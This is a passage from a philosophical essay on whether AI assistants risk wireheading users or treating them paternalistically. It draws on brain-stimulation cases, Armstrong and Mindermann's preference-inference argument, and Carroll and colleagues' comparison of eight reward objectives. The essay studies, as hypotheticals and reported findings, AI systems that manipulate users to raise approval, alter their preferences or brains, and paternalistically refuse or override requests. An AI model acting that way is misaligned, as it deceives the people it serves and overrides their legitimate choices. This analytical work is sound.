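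A refusal can also be paternalistic without taking anything away. Cornell imagines a host who serves no dessert because the guests are getting a little overweight. The guests had no right to dessert and can buy a cake on the way home, yet the host has clearly treated them paternalistically. A host who skipped dessert only because money was short would not have. Cornell quotes a definition from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin that fits this case better than Dworkin's. She defines paternalism as substituting your judgement for someone else's, on matters that are properly theirs, because you regard yours as superior. By her standard, an assistant that refuses to book Tom's climb because it thinks refusing is for his own good is paternalistic even if he can easily book it himself, though the refusal does him much less harm than if he can't.

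### If the AI really does know better

Mill gave two explicit reasons against paternalism by the state: adults usually know what is good for them better than their rulers do, and rulers will abuse a power to override people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that neither reason counts against paternalism that does make the person better off. It finds a stronger argument in Mill's view that choosing for oneself is a central part of a good life. An AI with excellent judgement makes all three arguments harder to defend.

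**People know their own good best.** An assistant that has read Alice's blood tests and the relevant medical research may well predict her health better than she can. But most of that advantage is information, which it can share with her. If she still wants the burger, the remaining disagreement is more likely to be about how much she values health, pleasure and independence, and she is still the better authority on that. London and Heidari expect helpers to misjudge other people's values often.

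Even an AI that is usually right can do harm by overriding people. Suppose it is right in 80% of its disagreements with Alice, and that a correct override benefits her by 1 unit while a wrong one harms her by 5 units, because it blocks something she had good reason to want. The average result of overriding her is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so she would be better off if the AI never did it. The AI could override her only when it is nearly certain, but this helps only if its certainty is reliable. The argument fails if the AI's record is good enough, so it is the weakest of the three against a very capable AI.

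**Power to override will be abused.** Mill had self-interested politicians in mind. An AI might have no selfish motives, but whoever trains it decides what it counts as good for people. *Positive Alignment* asks whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions have the standing to decide this, and who is accountable if the systems fail some groups. A company permitted to override users for their own good could also override them to keep them subscribed, and the two would look the same to users. Improving the AI's judgement would not prevent this abuse and may make it more effective.

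The number of people affected also matters. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) warns that well-meant nudging by large AI systems could become "a kind of soft totalitarianism". Part of the worry is that societies discover what works because different people try different things, and nudging everyone the same way would reduce that variety. A friend who talks Tom out of his climb affects one person, but an assistant with the same opinion could talk nearly every climber out of going.

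Overriding Alice may be bad for her even if the AI is always right about health and happiness and nobody can misuse it, because running her own life may be part of what makes it go well. Dworkin compares this idea to the view that entering the experience machine could not make anyone better off. If so, whether she gains from the interference is partly a question about values, which better predictions can't settle.

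If choosing is one good among several, though, a large enough gain in other goods could outweigh it. The value of choosing can even count in favour of interfering. Mill would not let people sell themselves into slavery, because doing so gives up all their later choices. An AI that knew how much Alice valued her independence could take that into account and still conclude that it should occasionally overrule her.

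Kantians avoid this result by treating a person's right to decide as a limit on what others may do to them, however much good overriding it would do. *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems* (2022) applies this view to AI and concludes that a system should not try to override users even if it predicts that their choices will be bad for them. The paper contrasts this view with "care respect", which emphasises attention to each person's particular needs and might favour meeting them against the person's stated wishes. Defenders of care respect don't favour paternalism as such, but they argue that people who depend on one another influence one another constantly, so leaving someone entirely alone isn't an option. They are right about the influence, but it doesn't follow that overruling Alice is no worse than advising her.

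### Two patients who asked to stay happy

Deep brain stimulation has already put doctors in a similar position. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, retells a case that the neurologist Matthis Synofzik published with two colleagues in 2012. A 33-year-old German man had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. After a battery change, Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety out of 10. At 1 volt his happiness was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At 4 volts his happiness reached 10 and his anxiety vanished. At 5 volts the feeling was "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety jumped to 7.

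They agreed on 3 volts, which left him at roughly normal levels of both. The next day he felt fine, but he asked Synofzik to turn the voltage up so he could be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused and explained that permanent elation might be unhealthy, since people need room for their moods to rise and fall. The man gave in, and after a while he stopped coming to his check-ups.

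Synofzik and his colleagues saw nothing wrong in principle with using stimulation to make people happier. They objected because it had little evidence of benefit, risked serious harm and cost a lot. A small change in the settings can turn a welcome lift in mood into mania, so they wanted doctors to consider how a patient's mood affects the rest of their life. They also argued that doctors need not raise stimulation above therapeutic levels when a patient asks, just as doctors don't let patients calibrate their own pacemakers.

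Frank replies that few people understand heart rhythms, but everyone is an expert on their own mood. The man's ratings partly support her, since he noticed that 5 volts was too much. But a rating describes a few minutes in a clinic and can't show what weeks at 4 volts would do to his work or friendships. Nautilus also recounts a 1986 case of an American woman who could control her own stimulation for chronic pain. She found it erotic, spent whole days pressing the button, neglected her family and developed an open sore on the finger she used. Her case is extreme and may not be typical, but it shows that a person can keep choosing stimulation that is ruining their life.

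Synofzik's refusal was at least partly paternalistic. The man depended on a specialist to change the setting, he hadn't agreed to leave it alone, and the main reason Synofzik gave him was the man's own good. Synofzik also refused openly and argued for his decision. The man's disappearance illustrates a practical problem described in *Adaptive Capitulation*, that people disengage from overly restrictive AI or find a way round it.

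In the other case, the Netherlands-based psychiatrist Damiaan Denys told a newspaper about a young woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The stimulation had not reduced her compulsions, but at one setting she suddenly felt very happy and begged him to leave it there. Denys answered that his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy, and switched the device off. He feared that his profession would otherwise be trading in happiness.

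A later ethical analysis of the case found this reason too weak on its own, because some accepted definitions of health include well-being. It put more weight on whether she was really better off. The philosopher Wayne Sumner holds that a person's well-being lies in being satisfied with their life, provided they know its true conditions and judge it by their own values. If her compulsions still kept her from working or seeing friends, and she knew the current caused her good mood, she might well conclude that her life hadn't improved. But she might also reasonably prefer being ill and happy to being ill and miserable. The analysis accepted that the stimulation would then improve her well-being, and that insisting on her misery could be paternalistic.

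The stimulation might also have impaired the judgement behind her request. A good mood alone doesn't make someone incompetent, and nothing in the published account suggests that she couldn't understand her situation. But the stimulation might have changed what she valued. The analysis followed the philosopher David DeGrazia, and also Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, in holding that such a change can be authentic if she identifies with it afterwards and both knows and approves of how it came about. Others require her approval before the change. Requiring that she know how the change came about protects her against hidden manipulation, but requiring her approval only afterwards gives a great deal of power to whoever controls the device.

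The analysis still concluded that switching off was generally justified, because respect for autonomy protects patients from unwanted treatment but doesn't oblige doctors to provide every treatment patients request. Doctors can also cite the limits of their expertise and the scarcity of surgical resources. Only part of this defence applies to an AI assistant. It usually needs few extra resources to answer one more request, and it has no profession whose limits it must respect, though its developer may decide what the service is for.

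Synofzik declined to add to his patient's happiness, but Denys also went further and took away a state his patient already had and wanted to keep. His case for doing so would have been stronger if he had first switched the device off temporarily, explained what it had and hadn't changed, and asked her again. A request made with the current off could still reflect her memory of how good it felt, as the German man's request at 3 volts may have, but the current would no longer be influencing her as she answered.

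## The argument that an AI must risk one failure or the other

Denys couldn't fully trust a request that the current might have produced, but setting it aside meant putting his own judgement in its place. An AI assistant is in a similar position whenever it has reason to doubt what someone says they want. Four premises turn this difficulty into a general argument:

1. What people say they want is an unreliable guide to their interests.
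2. An AI that maximises reported satisfaction will change the person wherever that is cheaper than changing the world.
3. An AI that discounts those reports needs some other standard for what is good for the person.
4. Acting on that standard against the person's objection is paternalistic.

The conclusion is that the AI risks a serious wrong either way: wireheading if it maximises the reports, and paternalism if it discounts them.

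This version is a reconstruction, because most of the relevant work covers only half of the problem. Petersen discusses wireheading but not paternalism, while London and Heidari concentrate on paternalism. Carroll and colleagues do state a dilemma, but with excessive caution in place of paternalism. They compared eight objectives for an AI whose user's preferences can change, and found that each one either risks influencing people in undesirable ways or is too cautious to be of much use.

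Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask how an AI could work out what an imperfectly rational person wants. They come closest to stating both halves of the argument in an appendix, where they describe drugging people or operating on their brains as human wireheading and warn that an AI trying to serve an irrational person as well as possible would take control away from that person. They don't discuss this as paternalism or argue that an AI must risk one failure or the other.

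### How unreliable the reports have to be

Premise 1 is true of some reports but not of many others. Someone who asks for an aisle seat nearly always has a good reason to want one. But a weaker claim is enough for the argument, namely that an AI can't always tell which reports to trust. *Constructive Alignment* goes further and treats a person's true well-being as something a system can never observe directly and must estimate from its interactions with them.

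Ratings also become less reliable once someone tries to raise them. A restaurant's ratings are useful while diners say what they thought of the food, but much less useful once the owner offers a free dessert for five stars. Similarly, Alice's ratings might track her interests well if her assistant ignores them, but badly if it looks for the easiest way to raise them.

### Obeying instructions and maximising approval

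An assistant can rely on what Alice says without maximising anything. If its rule is to carry out her instructions, it orders the burger when she asks for one, and it gains nothing by getting her to ask for salad instead. An assistant that maximises her approval can gain from changing her tastes, because they affect its score.

Suppose Alice rates her assistant 6 out of 10 each week while it encourages her to eat well, and would rate it 9 if she stopped worrying about her health. Getting her to stop takes four weeks of changing the subject, which annoys her and earns the assistant only 3 a week. It loses 12 points over those four weeks and then gains 3 a week, so it breaks even after eight weeks. If it plans further ahead than that, it gets a higher total rating by changing Alice.

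Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple class of models. In these models, a person has two possible sets of preferences, and the AI can permanently switch the person from one to the other with a single action. The AI maximizes the person's total satisfaction, as the person judges it at each moment. If the person's average satisfaction can be higher after the switch than it could ever be without the switch, every optimal plan over a long enough period includes the switch. A real system may not be capable enough to find such a plan, so a safer version of premise 2 is that the AI has an incentive to change the person.

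Some ways of changing a person are harmless. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) accepts learning, but rules out manipulation and induced addiction because people don't understand how they came to have the resulting preferences. An approval-maximiser would teach Alice to cook vegetables she loves if that were the easiest way to satisfy her, but it would switch to false comfort if that became easier.

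Developers trying to build an obedient assistant can also inadvertently reward it for seeking approval. Carroll and colleagues warn that, without special measures, training on people's comparisons of replies can reward a model for winning raters over by any available means, including flattery, an authoritative tone and hiding information. Rewarding an assistant for the number of instructions it completes would cause a similar problem, since it could improve its score by prompting Alice to give it many easy ones.

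An assistant that simply obeys avoids this pressure, but it will also order a week of grapefruit for the man on a statin. Obedience also doesn't guarantee that people stay in control of their lives. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) argues that people can lose agency even when nobody tries to mislead them. Still, carrying out a bad instruction is neither wireheading nor paternalism. The four premises therefore allow a third policy, deference, in which the assistant may warn the man about the grapefruit but leaves the decision to him.

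### Why more data does not supply the standard

Studying a person closely may not be enough for an AI to find the standard in premise 3. Suppose a smoker, Nina, buys a packet of cigarettes every morning and tells her doctor at every visit that she wants to quit. Even if her AI assistant can predict both perfectly, her behaviour fits at least four accounts of what she wants, and the right kind of help depends on which account is true.

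| Reading | What Nina wants | How she acts on her wants | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insincere smoker | To smoke and to have her doctor's approval | She always does what serves them | Buying her cigarettes and playing along with the talk |
| Weak-willed quitter | To stop smoking and to be honest about it | She serves them except when she can easily get cigarettes | Keeping cigarettes out of reach |
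| Perverse non-smoker | Not to smoke and to have her doctor's disapproval | She always does what defeats them | Keeping cigarettes out of reach and getting her to annoy her doctor |
| Creature of habit | Nothing | She would behave the same whatever she wanted | Nothing makes any difference |

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as two components. The reward function *R* scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. The planner *p* turns those wants into behaviour, and it includes all the person's biases. The person's behaviour is π = *p*(*R*), which is all that an observer can see. For any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner connects the two, so behaviour alone doesn't rule out any set of wants.

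The perverse reading comes from reversing both components of the insincere one. Let −*p* be a planner that treats every want as its opposite, so that (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π,

and the two readings predict exactly the same behaviour.

Watching Nina for longer doesn't show which reading is right. If she buys nicotine patches, the insincere reading still fits if she wants her partner to see her trying. If she buys them secretly, it still fits if she likes to think of herself as someone who tries. In Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, the ambiguity remains even though the AI already knows what the person would do in every situation.

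The AI can't avoid the risk by choosing a middle course either. For any policy it adopts, there is some set of wants under which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any full description of Nina's wants and biases must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour. The creature-of-habit reading needs little more than that, so it is about as simple as a reading can be. Reversing all the signs in a reading takes very little code, so the exact opposite of the right reading is about as simple as the right reading itself.

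Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though only as a conjecture, that the right reading is more complex than readings like the creature of habit. They point out how much detail human biases contain, and that thousands of years of thinking about rationality have not produced a simple theory of it. One could raise a similar puzzle about physics, where a "law" that merely lists everything that happens would fit all the data, yet physicists still find real laws. But the problem of the exact opposite doesn't depend on the conjecture. We reject the perverse reading of Nina because we assume that people don't systematically defeat their own aims, and we couldn't infer this from her behaviour.

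The AI researcher Paul Christiano makes a related point with his "easy goal inference problem". Suppose an AI has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open. A perfect model of Nina predicts that she will buy cigarettes tomorrow, and an assistant that imitated the model would buy them too. To do better than she does, the assistant needs a model of her mistakes, which Christiano calls "the main affair". Developers can't choose an error model just by checking how well it predicts behaviour, because all four readings of Nina predict her behaviour equally well. *preferences as an instinctive stance* similarly distinguishes treating people as having goals in order to predict them from doing so in order to satisfy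 their preferences.

### How far ordinary assumptions go

People may still be able to know what Nina wants. Her friends would dismiss the perverse and creature-of-habit readings at once, and most would probably believe she wants to quit. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Developers could build such assumptions into an AI. Christiano accepts that simple error models work well enough in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company.

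How many assumptions an AI would need is an open question. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which people label a few examples as biases or preferences and tell the AI that humans are at least weakly rational. The AI can then make sense of psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels, and learn the rest from them. Without those labels and that assumption, the AI could treat everything people write like a dishonest politician's speech, as behaviour that serves some purpose but is not reliable evidence of what they want.

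In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few labelled examples to separate them. In anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something, and he argues that this bias is formally very similar to a matter of taste. An AI might then do well on the labelled examples and go badly wrong elsewhere, and making it more intelligent would not help.

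Today's language models have learned from vast amounts of human writing and can discuss weak will and hypocrisy much as people do. This favours the optimistic scenario, at least for cases like Nina's. But shared assumptions help less where people disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about risky choices, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Nina's friends might disagree about an 85-year-old smoker who says, without much conviction, that he ought to stop.

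Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's post, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of, because some biases affect the two differently. For example, people give less weight to the future in their choices than in their statements. Nina's calm approval of a plan to keep cigarettes out of the house would support the weak-willed reading only if it were less biased than her actions. On the insincere reading, her approval could be just more talk. Martin accepts that the AI would still need some assumptions, but hopes it would need fewer.

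Premise 3 is therefore correct, but the standard can be modest. It might be what Nina would want if she were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also propose that a general-purpose assistant could follow an ideal of what a good assistant should be. People could include in that ideal a rule against overruling Nina about her own life, whatever the assistant concludes she wants.

### Correcting a plain mistake

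Suppose a tenant tells her assistant to pay her rent and mistypes one digit of the landlord's account number. The assistant has the correct number on file, so it fixes the digit and tells her. Correcting the number isn't paternalistic, because the assistant did what she meant and she doesn't object. Premise 4 applies only when the person objects, and most people stop objecting once they see this kind of mistake.

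But suppose she replies that the number she typed is right and tells the assistant to go ahead. She may know, for example, that the landlord changed banks last week. If the assistant still refuses for her own good, it is overruling her, even though they disagree only about a fact. This is weak paternalism, since both of them want the rent to reach the landlord. Holding the payment for an hour while she rings him might well be justified, particularly if the bank can't recover money sent to the wrong person. So premise 4 can be true even when the AI does nothing seriously wrong, and the argument's conclusion follows only if some of the interference it describes is unjustified.

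Premise 3 makes these cases harder to identify. If Nina is a weak-willed quitter, an assistant that refuses to order her cigarettes interferes only with a means that defeats her own ends, but if she is an insincere smoker, the same refusal overrides her ends. An assistant that assumes she is a weak-willed quitter could sincerely describe everything it does to her as help with her own goals. Her behaviour fits both readings, so the assistant can't justify choosing one on the grounds that it predicts her behaviour better.

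### Committing both failures at once

The same act can be both wireheading and paternalism, so an AI cannot always reduce the risk of one by accepting more of the other. Armstrong and Mindermann show how a single calculation can lead to such an act. Suppose an AI can operate on Alice's brain and give her new wants. It is 99% confident that her current wants would still be her true ones afterwards, and it assigns a 1% chance that her true wants would then be whatever she pursued after the operation. Since the AI chooses the new wants, it can pick ones that are extremely easy to satisfy.

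To put invented numbers on this, let leaving Alice alone be worth 10. If the operation hardly disturbs the things she cares about now, it is worth 9.8 by her present wants, and it might be worth 50 by the new ones. Its expected value is

0.99 × 9.8 + 0.01 × 50 = 10.2,

so the AI operates. Alice ends up satisfied because the AI gave her wants that it could easily satisfy, which is wireheading by changed desire. If she objected and the AI went ahead for her own good, it was paternalistic too.

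The AI might operate even without the 1% chance. Alice is not perfectly rational, so she will get less of what she wants than she would if she were. An AI that cared only about those wants would gain by making her perfectly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model doesn't yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination". They say that an AI overrides someone's wants when it puts that person in a situation where their own behaviour serves those wants badly. Because the model has no natural default for comparison, failing to make Alice perfectly rational also counts as overriding her wants.

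Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands* describes a whole society run this way. Robots called humanoids arrive in a small town with a directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They offer their services free, take over people's jobs, and then forbid anything that might be dangerous. When people resist, the humanoids operate on their brains so they can live happily under robot care. Sledge, the inventor who built them, tries to stop them and fails. They take him away for surgery, and he comes back with no memory of his former life, saying he is happy.

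The humanoids overrule Sledge for his own good and wirehead him in the same operation. Afterwards he no longer objects, so a developer who measured paternalism by counting complaints would conclude that the humanoids had become less paternalistic.

Following someone's earlier instructions can have a similar result. If Alice's assistant refuses to order her a burger in March, it can cite her instructions from January. That is a good defence if she wanted protection from temptation and is now tempted. But suppose her doctor has since told her that an occasional burger is fine, and she has thought it over and changed her mind. If the assistant still follows the January instructions, it is overruling her for her own good, based on a judgement she no longer shares.

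Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. Developers then train the chatbot to satisfy those wants over the long term. It may encourage the unhealthy patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again later might not reveal the problem, because he might repeat the preferences that the chatbot had reinforced.

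## Whose preferences count when the AI can change them

The developers of Charlie's therapy chatbot have to decide whether it should serve the preferences he had when he first opened the app, the ones he has now, or the ones he would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model to compare the possible choices.

The analysis starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. At each step the world is in a state *s*, and the AI takes an action *a* that leads to a new state *s*′. A reward function *R* scores what happened. The AI looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total score. The standard model assumes that *R* never changes.

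In Carroll and colleagues' version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, the score also depends on the person's cognitive state, θ. This covers everything in the person that affects how they judge events, including preferences, beliefs and moods. The score becomes *R*(θ; *s*, *a*, *s*′), and the AI's action can change θ as well as the world. A transition function gives the probability of each combined result:

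*T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*)

The same event can now get different scores depending on which "self" judges it. A self is the person in one cognitive state.

In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer by the next step. If it does nothing, he stays as he was or returns to it. His two selves score the AI's conduct as follows:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
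|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | +100 |

Before he converts, Bob wants never to see this material, even if he becomes a believer, but after converting he wants always to see it, even if he stops believing.

Suppose the AI adds up the scores that Bob gives at each step. Original Bob gives the first attempt at conversion −100, and converted Bob gives each later step 100. After two steps the total is 0, compared with 20 for doing nothing, and after three steps it is 100, compared with 30. An AI that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore convert him.

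Carroll and colleagues call a case like this normatively ambiguous, which means that no single policy is best according to every self the AI could bring about. In symbols, no policy π maximises

*V*(θ, π) = E[Σ *R*(θ; *s*, *a*, *s*′)], with the sum running over all steps taken under π,

for every reachable θ at once. Original Bob's best policy is to do nothing at every step, and converted Bob's is to show him conspiracy theories at every step.

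Carroll and colleagues give Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch, exactly the same numbers as Bob. Her AI trainer can nudge her to work out, which gives her energy. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100. Energised Diana scores it at +100, and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and won't want it. Many people would side with energised Diana, though Carroll and colleagues note that nudging her against her wishes could be paternalistic. It may seem obvious that the AI should listen to original Bob, but the mathematics is the same in both cases, so it can't explain why anyone would side with the original self for Bob and the altered self for Diana.

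### Influence compared with what?

To say that an AI influenced Bob, one has to say how he would have developed otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with an inaction policy, π₀, under which the AI does nothing at every step. The person's development under π₀ is the inaction baseline. A policy π influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the different courses that their cognitive states could take:

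P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π₀)

An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal for that objective influences the person. This definition includes side effects. If the best way to achieve an unrelated goal also changes people, the objective creates an influence incentive, even though the AI gains nothing from the change itself.

It is often unclear what would count as inaction. A news recommender has to recommend something, and Carroll and colleagues admit that treating ordinary news as its "inaction" is somewhat arbitrary. *Constructive Alignment* suggests that the right comparison for an educational system might be a human tutor. It also concedes that a no-intervention baseline is unsuitable when someone is already on a seriously harmful course, such as addiction. If a man is drinking himself to death, this baseline treats his continued drinking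 as natural, so his recovery would count as the AI's influence.

### Eight objectives

The eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared differ mainly in which version of the person does the judging. In the table, *r*(θ, *t*) is the score that version θ gives to step *t*. The person starts as θ₀, is θₜ at step *t*, and ends as θₙ.

| Objective | What the AI maximises | Why it appeals | How it fails |
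|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ *r*(θₜ, *t*) | The self who lives through a moment should judge it | It converts Bob if it plans three or more steps ahead |
| Final reward | Σ *r*(θₙ, *t*) | People often judge better in hindsight | It converts Bob even in a one-step plan |
| Initial reward | Σ *r*(θ₀, *t*) | The AI can't gain by changing the judge | It can trap people in their first preferences or push them away from them |
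| Natural shifts reward | Σ *r*(θ, *t*), averaged over the selves expected at step *t* under inaction | People can develop as they would have anyway | It gives up on helping them develop better than that, and can still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ *r*(θₜ, *t*), using only policies that keep to the inaction baseline | It rules out influence | It often leaves the AI with nothing useful to do |
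| Myopic reward | *r*(θₜ, *t*) for the current step only | The AI can't plan to change someone for later gain | Some influence pays immediately, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Σ *r*(θₚ, *t*), for one chosen self θₚ | The self with the best judgement decides | Someone has to choose that self |
| ParetoUD | No sum; it looks for a policy that no self rates below inaction | No self is worse off than without the AI | Often only inaction qualifies |

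Final reward gives the AI the most freedom to manipulate. If the AI converts Bob in a single step, it earns 100 for that step because the converted Bob judges it, whereas it would earn 10 for doing nothing. One example of privileged reward is AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is based on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

Several existing training methods resemble these objectives, although the comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions. Training a recommender system on clicks as they happen is close to optimizing real-time reward. Training a chatbot on people's judgments after they have read its replies is closer to optimizing final reward.

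Real-time reward can make an AI do something that every self opposes. Suppose a person's original self gives 5 for inaction and 0 for influence, and their altered self gives 25 and 20. Both selves prefer the AI to do nothing. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, but influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The AI influences them because the altered self gives higher scores to both actions.

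A hedonist could accept this result if the scores measured happiness on a common scale. But Carroll and colleagues assume that an AI learns the scores from people's feedback, and nothing guarantees that two selves use the same scale. Letting Bob adjust his scores wouldn't help, because if original Bob strengthened his objection from −100 to −1,000 to prevent his conversion, converted Bob could raise his own scores in response.

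### Holding to someone's first preferences

Initial reward seems safer, because the AI can't improve its score by changing the person's preferences. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later stops believing them, it will try to convert him again, because it is still scored by his original preferences. As with Charlie, asking Bob for his preferences again from time to time may not solve the problem.

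Carroll and colleagues describe a subtler version in Overcooked, a video game in which a person and a robot make soup together. Their imagined player at first enjoys only delivering finished soups, but comes to enjoy any task she does. If she puts an onion in a pot, she will start to like handling onions and so deliver fewer soups. A robot that maximises her initial preferences therefore has a reason to block her way to the pot, even when the onion would help the team. A robot that maximises real-time reward has the opposite incentive. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so she would have more to enjoy if she liked handling onions, and the robot could block the plates until she turned to the onions.

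Maximising initial reward can also push people away from the preferences it is meant to serve. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to, and once he was a poet he would dislike the life. An AI that maximises his initial preferences makes him a poet and keeps him one, although he now scores every step at −10. Natural shifts reward has the same result, because without the AI he would have gone on wanting to be a poet. Final reward leads to a strange plan: the AI keeps him writing until the last step and then lets him stop, so that his old ambition returns and he gives high scores to all those years of poetry.

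Carroll and colleagues count making Derek a poet as a failure, but this is open to dispute. He said he wanted to write poetry even at the cost of his happiness, and some people would admire an assistant that helped him do it. There is a stronger objection to keeping him a poet after he has tried it and wants to stop.

### Planning further ahead, or less far

Developers might try to prevent the AI from converting Bob by limiting how far ahead it plans, since converting him gives a higher total score only from the third step on. Long plans are risky because, by Carroll and colleagues' Theorem 1, a permanent switch that raises the person's average real-time score always gives a higher total after enough steps. Roughly, if the switch lowers the total by *C* once and then adds *g* per step, it gives a higher total after more than *C*/*g* steps, however large *C* is. Such a switch isn't necessarily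 bad for the person, since curing someone's depression could also raise their average score.

A news app that considers only the next click will serve clickbait, because people click on it now and lose trust in the app later. A longer plan accounts for the lost trust, which was one reason YouTube explored planning over longer periods. But a longer plan could also make it worthwhile to get users addicted to the app. In one constructed case, influence is optimal only if the AI plans between 6 and 15 steps ahead, so a developer could introduce the problem by either lengthening or shortening the plan.

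Developers may also misjudge how far ahead their system effectively plans. A video recommender can choose one video at a time and still favour those it predicts will lead to long viewing sessions. Carroll and colleagues show that if engineers keep retraining such a system on the results of its own choices, and its predictions are accurate enough, it will eventually choose as a long-term planner would.

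### Giving every self a veto

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own attempt to allow good influence without deciding which self is right. Its main requirement is "unambiguous desirability": every reachable self must rate the AI's policy at least as highly as inaction:

*V*(θ, π) ≥ *V*(θ, π₀) for every reachable θ

The AI must choose a policy that is Pareto efficient among those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another.

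This can permit real influence. Suppose Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI could persuade Taylor to do either. The undecided Taylor, the Taylor who wants to cook and the Taylor who wants to teach disagree about which career is best, but all three think that staying stuck is worst, so the AI may push Taylor into either career. *Constructive Alignment* is therefore not quite right that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD. Inaction always passes the desirability test, but the efficiency requirement excludes it here because better policies also pass. A weakness of the test is that it doesn't require the AI to ask Taylor which career to choose, or to persuade Taylor honestly.

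More often, at least one self objects. Original Bob vetoes his conversion, and tired Diana vetoes the nudge. The veto also extends to selves that only manipulation could create. Suppose a language app could convince a user that learning Spanish would betray her country. The self who believed this would prefer no lessons, so the app is not allowed to teach her Spanish, even if nobody intends to convince her. A more persuasive AI can create more of these selves, so more selves have a veto.

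In another example the test seems too lenient. A man wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. This plan passes because all his possible selves would rather he drank two units than one. But his own daily score falls from −1 to −5, because he is now anxious and still missing his target. The selves judge only how much he drinks, so none can object to his becoming the anxious self.

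### What the comparison proves

Carroll and colleagues need only one example to show that an objective can fail, but the failure of eight objectives doesn't prove that all objectives must fail, and they conclude only that there may be no straightforward solution. Their examples are deliberately simple, and they acknowledge that readers may disagree with their verdicts. They list each objective's best policy for five of the examples, and in none of these do they mark constrained real-time reward or ParetoUD as clearly behaving badly. They object to both because these objectives would often prevent an AI from helping.

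Some experimental evidence also suggests that incentives to influence users matter in practice. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) describes training a safety-trained model to earn users' thumbs-up. This raised the model's score but also led it to manipulate some users in rare cases.

The cases of Bob and Diana provide the most general argument. A rule that considers only the model's states, actions, scores and transitions must treat them alike. If the AI should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, no such rule can be right about both. Someone who thinks the AI should leave Diana alone too can reject the argument. One could also reply that if the cases differ morally, a complete description would include the difference. Carroll and colleagues accept that their description is incomplete, but doubt that developers could get people to express everything relevant as scores. This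 is a serious practical difficulty, but an AI with more information about the person might still treat both correctly.

Excessive caution also differs from paternalism. An AI that leaves Diana on the couch may be useless to her, but it hasn't interfered with her. The trainer that nudges her for her own good while she objects is influencing her, and is more likely to be paternalistic.

Caution can become paternalistic when someone asks for help. Suppose energised Diana asks the trainer to nudge her every morning next week. If it refuses because it thinks she would be better off staying as she is, it replaces her judgement about her own development with its own. Refusing because its developers couldn't decide which Diana it should serve also fails her, but isn't paternalistic. So even a proof that every objective leads to either bad influence or excessive caution wouldn't show that an AI must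 risk either wireheading people or treating them paternalistically.

### Preferences about one's own preferences

The original Bob probably doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist, whereas Diana, even when tired, may wish she were someone who liked exercise. These are meta-preferences, or preferences about which preferences to have or how they may change. *Recognising the importance of preference change* gives the example of people who have racist or sexist instincts and would rather not have them. How a preference forms matters too. Someone might be glad to acquire a taste for opera by going to performances, but not through subliminal messages.

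Carroll and colleagues' model can't represent such preferences directly, so they suggest letting each self score changes from one self to another. The man who wanted to drink more water could then object to the AI making him anxious.

*Constructive Alignment* proposes using meta-preferences as limits on what an AI may do. The AI tries to improve its best estimate of the person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

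- **Inner coherence:** it must limit conflict among the person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should have few regrets when they look back at the end.
- **Bounded influence:** their preferences must stay within a set distance of a baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it must not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape their preferences.
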